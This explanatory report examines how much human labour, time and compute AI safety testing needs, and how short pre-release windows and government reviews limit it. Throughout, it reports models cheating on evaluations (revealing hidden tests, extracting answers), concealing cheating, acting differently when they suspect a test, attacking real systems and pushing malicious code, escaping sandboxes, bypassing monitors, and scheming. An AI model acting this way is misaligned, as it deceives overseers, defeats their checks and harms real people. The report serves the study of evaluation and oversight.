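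Zero Energy further supports the pessimists. Two models broke into a network with no planted way in, and the skilled people who built that network had misconfigured its router. That mistake only made a result harder to interpret, but a similar one in a sandbox's outer boundary could have let the agents out.

AISI's benchmark SandboxEscapeBench measures whether agents can break out of common kinds of sandbox. Testers can use it to check whether a sandbox is already too weak for a given model. But, as in other capability tests, a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, and the result can't show what the next model will do.

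Irregular takes a position between the two views. It believes that better use of existing safeguards would have prevented most incidents of this kind, but that this may stop being true as models improve. The evidence from 2026 fits this position well. For now, closing unneeded connections and checking that tasks are solvable would remove much of the danger with modest effort. When a model can find unknown flaws by itself, a tester also has to plan for the sandbox to fail. That means keeping valuable systems and working passwords out of reach and having someone on duty who can stop the run. AISI now says that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

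## How much human work does the testing need?

Besides compute, a test needs people to build the tasks, time human experts on them, get the best performance out of the model, read the transcripts, attack the safeguards and judge the alerts. Most of these jobs need someone who could do a good part of the agent's work themselves. For example, a reviewer who can't follow an attack on a web server can't tell whether the agent found the intended flaw or took a forbidden shortcut.

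### Building tasks and timing people

Each task needs clear instructions, a working computer environment, a program that scores the result, and a check that the intended solution works. Even careful builders make mistakes. When METR (2026) revised the software tasks it uses to estimate time horizons in January, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed another 53, or two in five in total. These tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent score without doing the work. METR also added 73 tasks, many of them long, which made its estimates more precise. The upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

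To express a task's difficulty in hours, testers need to know how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. But METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Before the revision, it had measured times for 6 of 14, so it has been adding long tasks without timing more people on them.

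Money is only part of the reason. In a separate study, METR assumed that skilled work costs $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, having three people attempt each of the 26 untimed tasks would cost about $94,000 if every task took eight hours, and $468,000 if every task took a 40-hour week. A large lab could easily pay that, but for each of the 78 attempts, it would still have to find an expert who can set aside between a day and a week. Some attempts would fail and produce no completion time.

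For still longer work, METR has relied on recollection. A separate study looked at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated the human effort behind past improvements by interviewing two of the most active contributors, and also got an estimate from an AI model. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, but METR calls the figure very uncertain.

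In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its human comparison on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. As with AISI's estimated times, a consistent error would distort the horizons but not their doubling time. But a company needs an accurate horizon to know whether its model can do work that would take an attacker a week.

Having too few hard tasks causes a similar problem. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit.

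METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks and lists eleven contributors. Some of the new tasks have no automatic scoring. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. As tests move towards work that requires judgement, people have to do more of the grading, as well as building the tests.

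### Getting the model to try

An agent can fail a task because nobody set it up properly. AISI studied transcripts of its own tests, in which nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 attempted each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. One model refused in at least 30% of its attempts. It typed its apologies into the answer-submission tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Automatic scoring counts refusals as failures, so the score alone may have understated the model's skill.

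Three other models gave up on some tasks and asked for help or told the absent user what to do next. AISI thinks that different prompts might have kept some of the models working. To find such prompts, an engineer has to read failed runs, guess at the cause, change the set-up and try again. The work done for one model doesn't fully carry over to the next. When METR moved its tests to new software, two of the five models it compared scored significantly lower.

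Developers can save outsiders some of this effort because they know how to get good results from their own models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its harness, along with a version of the model called "railfree".

### How long it takes to read the transcripts

AISI's study produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If they average 10,000 words and a reviewer reads 250 words a minute without stopping, each transcript takes 40 minutes and the whole set takes 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. This estimate is optimistic because a transcript full of commands and error messages is much slower to read than ordinary prose.

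Reviewing a random sample of 300 transcripts would take one person 200 hours, or five working weeks. If none of them showed a particular fault, its rate would be below about 1% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. A sample of that size is large enough to catch a model that refuses a third of its tasks, but too small to find rare events. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, six of which contained attacks on real systems. A random sample of 300 would have had about a 1% chance of including any of those six.

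After its July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At ten seconds a message, a person would need about 11,000 hours to read them. AISI therefore used software for most of the search and reserved expert reading for the runs in the incident.

### Why a score needs a reader

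METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluation can depend on people reading what the model did. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

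METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheated run as a failure shows that the model didn't do the task as intended, but it can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. In a safety test, underestimating ability is more dangerous than overestimating it. Excluding the cheated runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

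METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

Sol is not an isolated case. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI ran models on capture-the-flag tasks with a defined scope and rules, without prompting them to cheat. An AI monitor then read the agent's reasoning and actions in each run and flagged anything outside the scope or against the rules.

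Five models did 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, or about 260 of 2,375 runs in total. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked machines outside the exercise or probed the scoring software. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some attempts.

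The agent's written reasoning isn't enough to show whether it cheated. Models often cheated without mentioning it, and some considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI therefore also has people review transcripts for every capability result it publishes, and it believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Reading the 260 flagged runs alone would take about 170 hours, at 40 minutes each.

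Most attempts to cheat don't produce a false success. Hamin and Edelman, of the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's old transcripts for runs that had succeeded by cheating. They found that at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs had, depending on the benchmark and the method of cheating. The highest figure came from a cyber test in which agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw. Testers sometimes make cheating easy by accident, as when CAISI left one task's solution in a configuration file and agents found it.

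*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is much worse than such audits suggest. It examines 1,518 runs by 22 models on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, and concludes that cheating inflates scores far beyond the models' real ability. Earlier audits of Cybench had found cheating in 0.3 to 3.4% of runs. Cybench walkthroughs are on the internet, and CAISI's agents had also looked for them there, so cheating may be less of a problem on private tests. But if a company quotes a Cybench score without having checked the runs, readers have to trust that cheating didn't inflate it much.

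### When a model suspects a test

Forbidden actions leave traces in a transcript. But if a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, its transcript may look the same as one from a model that always behaves well.

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test runs without misbehaving. By the rule of three, this seems to rule out a misbehaviour rate above 1 in 1,000. But if the agent recognised the test in nine runs out of ten, and always behaves when it does, only the other 300 runs show how it acts when it treats its work as real. Those runs rule out only rates above 1 in 100. The tester doesn't know how often the agent recognised the test, so there is no simple way to correct the figure.

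Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it investigated the attacks its models had made on real systems. It built a simulated copy of the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of runs, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about inferring from these runs what they would do on a real system.

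According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because training improved them or because they are more aware of being tested. Anthropic supports the training explanation with a separate test, in which adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning (a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on). That is some support, but it doesn't rule out awareness as part of the explanation.

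Testers also can't simply believe a model when it writes that nothing is real. In July, Anthropic concluded from the models' written reasoning that they had attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from the written reasoning alone. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the original transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same tool outputs without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

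AISI's researchers found a similar pattern when they investigated their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that too easily decides its victims are fictional is also dangerous outside a test. But the advice doesn't help testers interpret a clean result, which remains ambiguous.

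METR found Sol's cheating and attempts at concealment fairly easy to see. If later models showed much less of this behavior, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't determine whether they have. Finding out would take someone with deep access to the company's internal systems and enough time to understand them.

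### Attacking safeguards and judging alerts

To attack safeguards, testers have to think of requests and routes that the designers didn't expect, which is hard to turn into a checklist. In a pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring, with access to code, documentation and some of the technical staff. They found several flaws and reported them to OpenAI in a 61-page document, according to CNA. Someone accompanied both researchers on site, so even a small outside review takes up some of the company's staff time.

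Monitoring creates work whenever it raises an alert. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reported in September, citing Axios, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails, mostly in internal safety tests. Most were not known to have caused tangible harm. If there were 20,000 incidents and each took a person 15 minutes to judge, the work would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years for one full-time worker. Reviewers may not be able to decide quickly, because they have to know what the task allowed and whether the system the agent touched was part of the test.

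### Who is available to do it

AI companies don't routinely publish how many people test a model before release, how many hours they spend on it, or what share of the transcripts anyone reads. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell from a long test report how many people reviewed the results or whether they had time to do it carefully.

The public numbers are incomplete. Anthropic has moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This is a large shift, but those fields cover much more than testing, and we can't tell from the figure how many of the 150 evaluate models. Anthropic has also given METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate its four cyber incidents. METR has to staff that investigation while it builds harder tasks and evaluates new models.

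Outside bodies compete for staff with the companies they examine. In Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 newsletter, Celia Ford describes how AI companies are hiring away independent experts. American professors of philosophy, political science and economics earn median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Companies also offer access to models that outsiders can't study. Ford argues that every expert they hire is lost to non-profit and public research.

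Her examples are economists and philosophers, so they are only indirect evidence about security testers. The loss to testing as a whole may also be smaller than the loss to outside bodies, since someone who moves from AISI to a lab may keep testing models, though no longer as an independent check. Companies worry that outside evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals, which makes it harder to share the few experts available.

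### Could AI do the work instead?

AI already does much of the reading at low cost. In AISI's transcript study, a model looked for a particular statement, such as a refusal, in every message the agents had written. Checking 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30, or 33 pence each. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100. A person paid the $150 an hour that METR assumes would cost $100 per transcript if each took 40 minutes to read, although one careful reading could answer many questions.

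Some searches would be impractical without AI. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would need about 153,000 hours, or 85 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how well Claude would recognise a new kind of incident.

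Automated graders still make too many mistakes to be relied on without human review. In the international joint exercise, they disagreed with people on roughly a quarter of the tasks. AISI found that its scanner was more reliable when reading one message at a time than when reading whole transcripts, but a harmful plan can be spread over many messages. AISI only spot-checked the scanner's results, and says a statistical check would have been better. It had published a statistical method for assessing such graders in July 2025, three months before the study came out.

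Anthropic's searches show two ways automated review can fail. The first search, carried out by AI agents, missed a whole set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR. It later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These caught the other incidents but would have missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, which involved Mythos 5. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A company might therefore do better to use several kinds of monitor, including one that looks at actions without reading the agent's explanation.

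An imperfect grader can still save a lot of work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and a grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. It flags 585 runs, of which 90 involve cheating. People can read all 585 and clear the 495 honest ones in 390 hours, compared with about 6,700 hours to read all 10,000.

The ten cheating runs that the grader missed are harder to find because they are among the 9,415 runs it passed. A random sample of 300 of those has only about a 28% chance of including any of the ten. Testers can estimate the miss rate by trying the grader on runs in which people have already found cheating, as AISI did with its monitor. But if agents invent a new way to cheat, the old examples may make the grader look better than it is. Someone has to keep reading unflagged runs and adding new examples, especially when a new model comes out.

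AI can also take over some of the search for jailbreaks, as Anthropic's automated system has shown, but it has done worse at designing tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's November update, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are too few to support a general conclusion, and newer models may improve quickly. For now, people have to do the part of test design that depends most on judgement, including imagining failures that no model has yet shown.

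People miss some of those failures too. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has now added one, and expects that other gaps remain. Looking for those gaps and checking transcripts both take time, and AISI warns that faster releases could leave outside testers too little time to produce results they can trust.

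## How much time is there to test before a release?

Outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the company capped how much they could send through it. They hit the cap quickly and couldn't finish large tests before the release.

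The 355 runs in AISI's cyber suite, at up to 50 million tokens each, could use 17.75 billion tokens. If the company capped the connection at 2 million tokens a minute, one tester would need a little over six days to run the whole suite. If four testers each ran it and shared the connection equally, they would need almost 25 days. A bigger budget wouldn't shorten the testing time, because only the company can raise the cap.

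Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. This makes it hard for testers to insist on more time.

### A week or two with the model

Complaints about short testing times predate the current agents. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That answer is reasonable for tests made up of short exchanges, since a program can send thousands of prompts in an hour, but it is weaker for agents, because automation doesn't shorten a run that takes a week.

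Some of the reports that companies and testers publish about a model give the dates of outside testing. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects them, including these four:

| Model | Month of release | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About one week for most of the work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Access seven days before launch |
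| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | Eight days |

These testers did different kinds of work, so the four testing windows can't show a trend, but they suggest that a week or two was already common in 2025. The agents have changed more. A week is plenty of time for hour-long runs, but the longest MirrorCode run took 19 days, longer than any of these windows.

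The testers also can't spend the whole window running tests. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends allowing enough time to evaluate a model rigorously, check the quality of the results and report back to the company before release. If checking and reporting take three days, SecureBio has only five of its eight days left for testing. The model may also change during the window. AISI got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had to split its eight days between two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5.

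AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI says that it fixed the weakness, and that its own outside testers confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But AISI couldn't properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI also used outside testers, but AISI was the obvious choice to check the fix because it had found the weakness. Given how quickly it found the jailbreak, a few more days might have been enough to test the final version.

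### Seven weeks at the top

Companies hurry to release models because a lead doesn't last long. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the model at the top of the index changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed there for about seven weeks. A company that holds back its best model for six weeks of extra testing may lose most of its time with the best model on the market.

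Across the industry, a major model comes out every seven weeks, but each company releases them less often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, and GPT-6 Astra followed in early September, about ten weeks later. Those ten weeks have to cover training and repairs as well as tests. A company can give each model more time by developing several at once, but its testers then have several to examine at once.

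### What money can't speed up

If a test needs 1,000 runs of two weeks each, a company with enough chips can do them all at the same time and have the results in two weeks. With twice as many chips it could do 2,000 runs, but it would still wait two weeks, because each step in a run depends on the one before. For example, an agent can't repair a program until it has seen how the program failed.

The wait gets longer when a test finds something. Suppose a company tests an agent in two-week runs and finds that it sometimes deletes backups. The company retrains the model and tests it again, finds a different fault, repairs that and tests a third time:

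total time = 3 tests × 2 weeks + 2 repairs

The tests alone take six weeks. If each repair takes three days, the total is almost seven weeks, which is how long the median model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. If the company skipped the last test, it would release a version that nobody had tested for the full two weeks, and repairs can introduce new faults.

Faster computers can shorten a test, but only up to a point. If an agent spends half of a two-week run generating text and half waiting for other programs to finish, a model that writes twice as fast cuts the run to ten and a half days. Even an infinitely fast model would need a week. Testers can shorten some of the waiting in a simulation, for instance by moving the clock forward when the agent is waiting for an email. They can't do that when the agent is waiting for real software to compile or for a second model to finish training.

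Splitting the work among sub-agents would also shorten the test, but if customers will run a single agent for two weeks, a two-day test of a team is a poor substitute for testing that agent over the full two weeks.

### When agents work for months

Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who wants companies to plot performance against compute, expects this problem to get much worse. In his lecture slides for Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026), he imagines agents that work for months with a trillion tokens of context. He says the only way to know for sure what such an agent will do, or be able to do, after a month is to run it for a month.

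He concludes that if agents' working periods grow longer than the time it takes to develop a new model, a company can't test an agent for its full working period without delaying the release. By the time the test ended, the company would have the next model ready, which would need an equally long test.

A seven-week working period isn't far-fetched, since the 19-day run lasted more than a third of that time. But agents work quickly, so few customers have a single task that would take seven weeks. Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours for a MirrorCode program that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At that speed, seven weeks of continuous work would equal about 3 to 27 years of one person's work. Brown's scenario fits ongoing jobs better, such as guarding a network or running an online shop, where an agent may stay on duty for months without ever doing a very long task.

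Long runs may also add less than he assumes. In *Humans Don't Just Sample*, joyemang33 looked at a two-week programming contest from 2022. The best human competitors kept improving throughout, while current agents stopped improving within 24 hours. In a contest like that, testers would learn nearly everything about an agent's ability on the first day. But this is only one contest, and joyemang33 thinks agents' strategies have a lot of room to improve. A better harness could change when agents stop improving, so testers would have to keep checking.

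A plateau in ability is also a bad reason to stop watching an agent's behaviour. The OpenAI agents that looked for ways to cheat in July had mostly been given tasks they couldn't solve. An agent that stops making progress by the second day may spend the next twelve days looking for ways to cheat.

Elapsed time probably does not matter in itself. An agent that waits three days for a reply is unlikely to have changed in the meantime. But an agent's situation changes during a long run, as it meets more obstacles and its harness condenses its early instructions to make room for newer text. Other agents may also leave messages or working passwords for it to find, as they did in the incidents at OpenAI and AISI. Irregular found that agents usually went out of bounds hundreds of turns into a run, which supports Brown's worry but suggests counting steps instead of days.

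If the situation is what matters, testers may be able to recreate it without waiting. They could give an agent a full memory, a history of failures and a folder of notes from earlier agents, then watch what it does next. But they would have to guess what a month of work would leave behind.

Testers can use short runs to estimate the risk of long ones only if they assume something about how the risk changes over time. Suppose 1,000 agents each work for one day and none misbehaves. By the rule of three, the risk is probably no more than 0.3% a day. If the risk stays the same every day, the chance of misbehaviour in a 30-day job is at most about 9%, which is already too high for many jobs. But one-day runs can't detect misbehaviour that only starts in the second week. Better ways of predicting long runs from short ones might help, but a company would still need some full-length runs to check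 the predictions.

Brown is right that certainty would take at least a month of testing, and even that wouldn't be enough, because a single month-long run could easily miss a fault that affects one agent in fifty. But a company can make a sensible decision without certainty. His argument is strongest for behaviour that builds up slowly in jobs with no natural end, which is also where there is the least evidence.

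His slides also make the more hopeful point that an ability that costs $1 million to use today might cost $100 next year. A company that pays for some very expensive runs now could see what ordinary customers will be able to do later, and use the time to prepare. *The Price of Progress* estimated a much slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year, which would bring $1 million down only to between $100,000 and $200,000 and give companies longer to prepare. Either way, these runs reveal abilities that extra compute brings out, but they give little warning of how an agent will behave after a month of work.

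### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks public release, the deadline assumed so far, is the wrong one. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. In his view, a clever model with bad aims would already do damage during training or internal tests. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this hard to dismiss, since it happened during a test and the agents didn't need a grand plan to cause it.

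METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made a similar argument a year and a half earlier. METR considers testing before release probably necessary but not sufficient. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, the company can withdraw it and stop its own staff from using it. Training is harder to undo, because once a dangerous model exists, someone may steal it even if the company stops work on it.

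One response is to spread the tests out. AISI proposed early on that testers examine a model at several points in its life, such as when it beats the previous best model during training or gains a new tool after release. OpenAI has since moved one of its deadlines earlier, and now requires Astra and similar models to undergo an alignment evaluation before anyone inside the company may use them. This protects the company's systems better than a test just before release, but it leaves less time for the test.

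Apollo Research wants to go further by letting outsiders examine the training itself. Its post *We need 3rd party training run assessments* is mainly about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. A model that schemes well might look normal in its final tests, but earlier in training it may not yet have learned to hide its aims, and its written reasoning might reveal them. Apollo estimates a more than roughly 50% chance that scheming would be visible during training but much harder to see afterwards, though it says this is very uncertain. Nobody has yet caught a model like this outside an experiment, so the estimate is an informed guess.

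The developer may also remove the evidence accidentally. Suppose its staff notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and train it on examples whose reasoning looks better. The passages disappear, and the staff do the same the next time. After enough rounds, the model may have learned to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it is about to do. Each round was a sensible decision, but a tester who sees only the finished model cannot tell how many there were.

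To catch this, Apollo Research proposes three levels of access:

- Testers examine checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from partway through training. They need to see the model's full written reasoning.
- Testers inspect the training data, including the exercises the model practises on and the way the developer scores them.
- The developer keeps a record of what went wrong during training and how it responded, and shares the record with the testers.

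All of this is commercially sensitive. A rival could use large amounts of a model's reasoning to train a copy, and the details of a training method may fit into a few sentences that a tester would remember. The post suggests that testers work on the developer's own machines, with limits on how much data can leave, and start with old training runs or a small slice of a recent one. In the easiest version, which could begin now, outsiders would write a fixed set of tests, and the developer would run them on its own checkpoints and send back the transcripts. But the outsiders would have to ask the developer to run more tests to follow up on anything odd.

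Apollo Research doesn't expect these tests to delay releases, because they can run while training continues. That seems right unless the tests find a problem, in which case the company has to either stop and investigate or keep training a model it has reason to distrust. When a two-week test of a checkpoint ends, its results describe the model as it was two weeks earlier, and the finished model still needs its own test. Apollo plans to offer these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the idea, but it acknowledges in the post that the science for them barely exists yet.

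### The government's 30 days

Outside testers depend on companies' goodwill for testing time, but a government can ask for more and expect to get it. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to let CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examine their models before release. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

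In June the government went much further and forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all customers, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* recounts. Two weeks later it allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned within days. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to around 20 organisations at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that Hashim cites that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview.

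These delays gave people more time to test, but the government had no published standard for what would make a model safe to release. Hashim still thinks the government was right to act. One reported reason for holding back GPT-5.6 was to let officials finish building their own tests, so at least some of the delay went into preparing for a review instead of carrying one out.

President Trump had signed an order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that was meant to make such reviews routine. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, a select group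 that gets it early. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

The 30-day limit was a compromise. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order gives the government at most 30 days, and a developer could offer less. But the public release comes after the partners' early access, so the total time before the public gets the model may be longer. Thirty days is enough for two of the two-week runs in the earlier example, with two days between them for the repair, but not for the third test.

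It is hard to judge how the arrangement works in practice because the government has kept the details secret. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the government announced the final framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measures it uses or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies had read it while most open-source developers had not. Small developers that haven't seen the rules can't plan a release around the review.

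It is also unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments, a gap that Conner (2026) lists in *The Many Open Questions*. If it does, AISI could lose its early access to American models, even as the framework gives another government an extra 30 days.

Time helps little without people to do the testing. CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA. The NSA may have far more capacity, but its tests are classified, so outsiders can't check them.

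Morris notes that the 30 days also come too late for accidents during development. A separate, voluntary agreement partly addresses this. In the White House Accord, signed in September, six companies promised to monitor their models during training as well as after release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027.

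Two members of Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, introduced a bill on 10 November that would make the reviews compulsory. The NSA would have 30 days to examine each covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would also need a review before deploying a substantially modified model, and would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations. The bill has gone to two House committees.

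Sixty days would be enough for all three two-week tests, with 18 days left for repairs. But if the government doesn't finish its review in time, the bill lets the company release the model anyway. This protects developers from indefinite delays, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because the agency had too few staff to review it in time.

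## How does a lab's compute supply limit the testing it can afford?

A company needs chips as well as time to run safety tests. People who blame limited testing on a lack of compute may mean one of three things. The company may have too few chips for all its work. It may have enough over a year but too few free in the weeks before a launch, when they are also needed for training and serving customers. Or it may have plenty but let outside testers use very few. Buying more chips helps only a company that is short of them all year. A company that runs short before launches needs to plan better, and outside testers' access depends on how much the company is willing to share.

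### A test campaign against a year's chips

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, or about $49 million a day. The table compares that daily spending with the costs of the test campaigns, calculated earlier using the formula. Each campaign covers three versions of a model in four settings.

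| Test campaign | Cost at public prices | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much on compute |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's suite of cyber tasks | $42,600 | 75 seconds |
| Ruling out misbehaviour in 1 of 1,000 short runs | $360,000 | 10 minutes |
| Ruling out misbehaviour in 1 of 10,000 long runs | $72 million | 35 hours |
| Ruling out misbehaviour in 1 of 100,000 long runs | $720 million | 15 days |

Even these times are probably too long, because a lab doesn't pay public prices for its own model. Anthropic spends about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue. If the same ratio applied to test runs, the $72 million campaign would cost Anthropic about $11 million.

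But Anthropic also told investors that customers want more compute than it has. If a test uses chips that would otherwise have served paying customers, the company also loses those sales, and the real cost is closer to the full $72 million. If the chips would have stood idle overnight, the test costs little more than the electricity.

At either price, a shortage of chips over the year could explain why nobody rules out failures as rare as 1 in 100,000, but not why a lab of this size would skimp on its cyber tests.

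### The weeks before a launch

The $72 million campaign would need 10,000 agents working at once for three weeks. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, so the campaign would need about a third as many agents as the company already runs. It would use between 1% and 7% of Anthropic's compute over the three weeks, depending on whether the company's own costs or public prices are the better guide. That is possible, but another team would have to give up the chips.

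Money doesn't quickly fix a shortage of computing capacity for testing. At the end of June, Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). But it buys its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If a company finds in the last month before a launch that it needs more test machines, it has to rent them or take them from its own training runs or customers.

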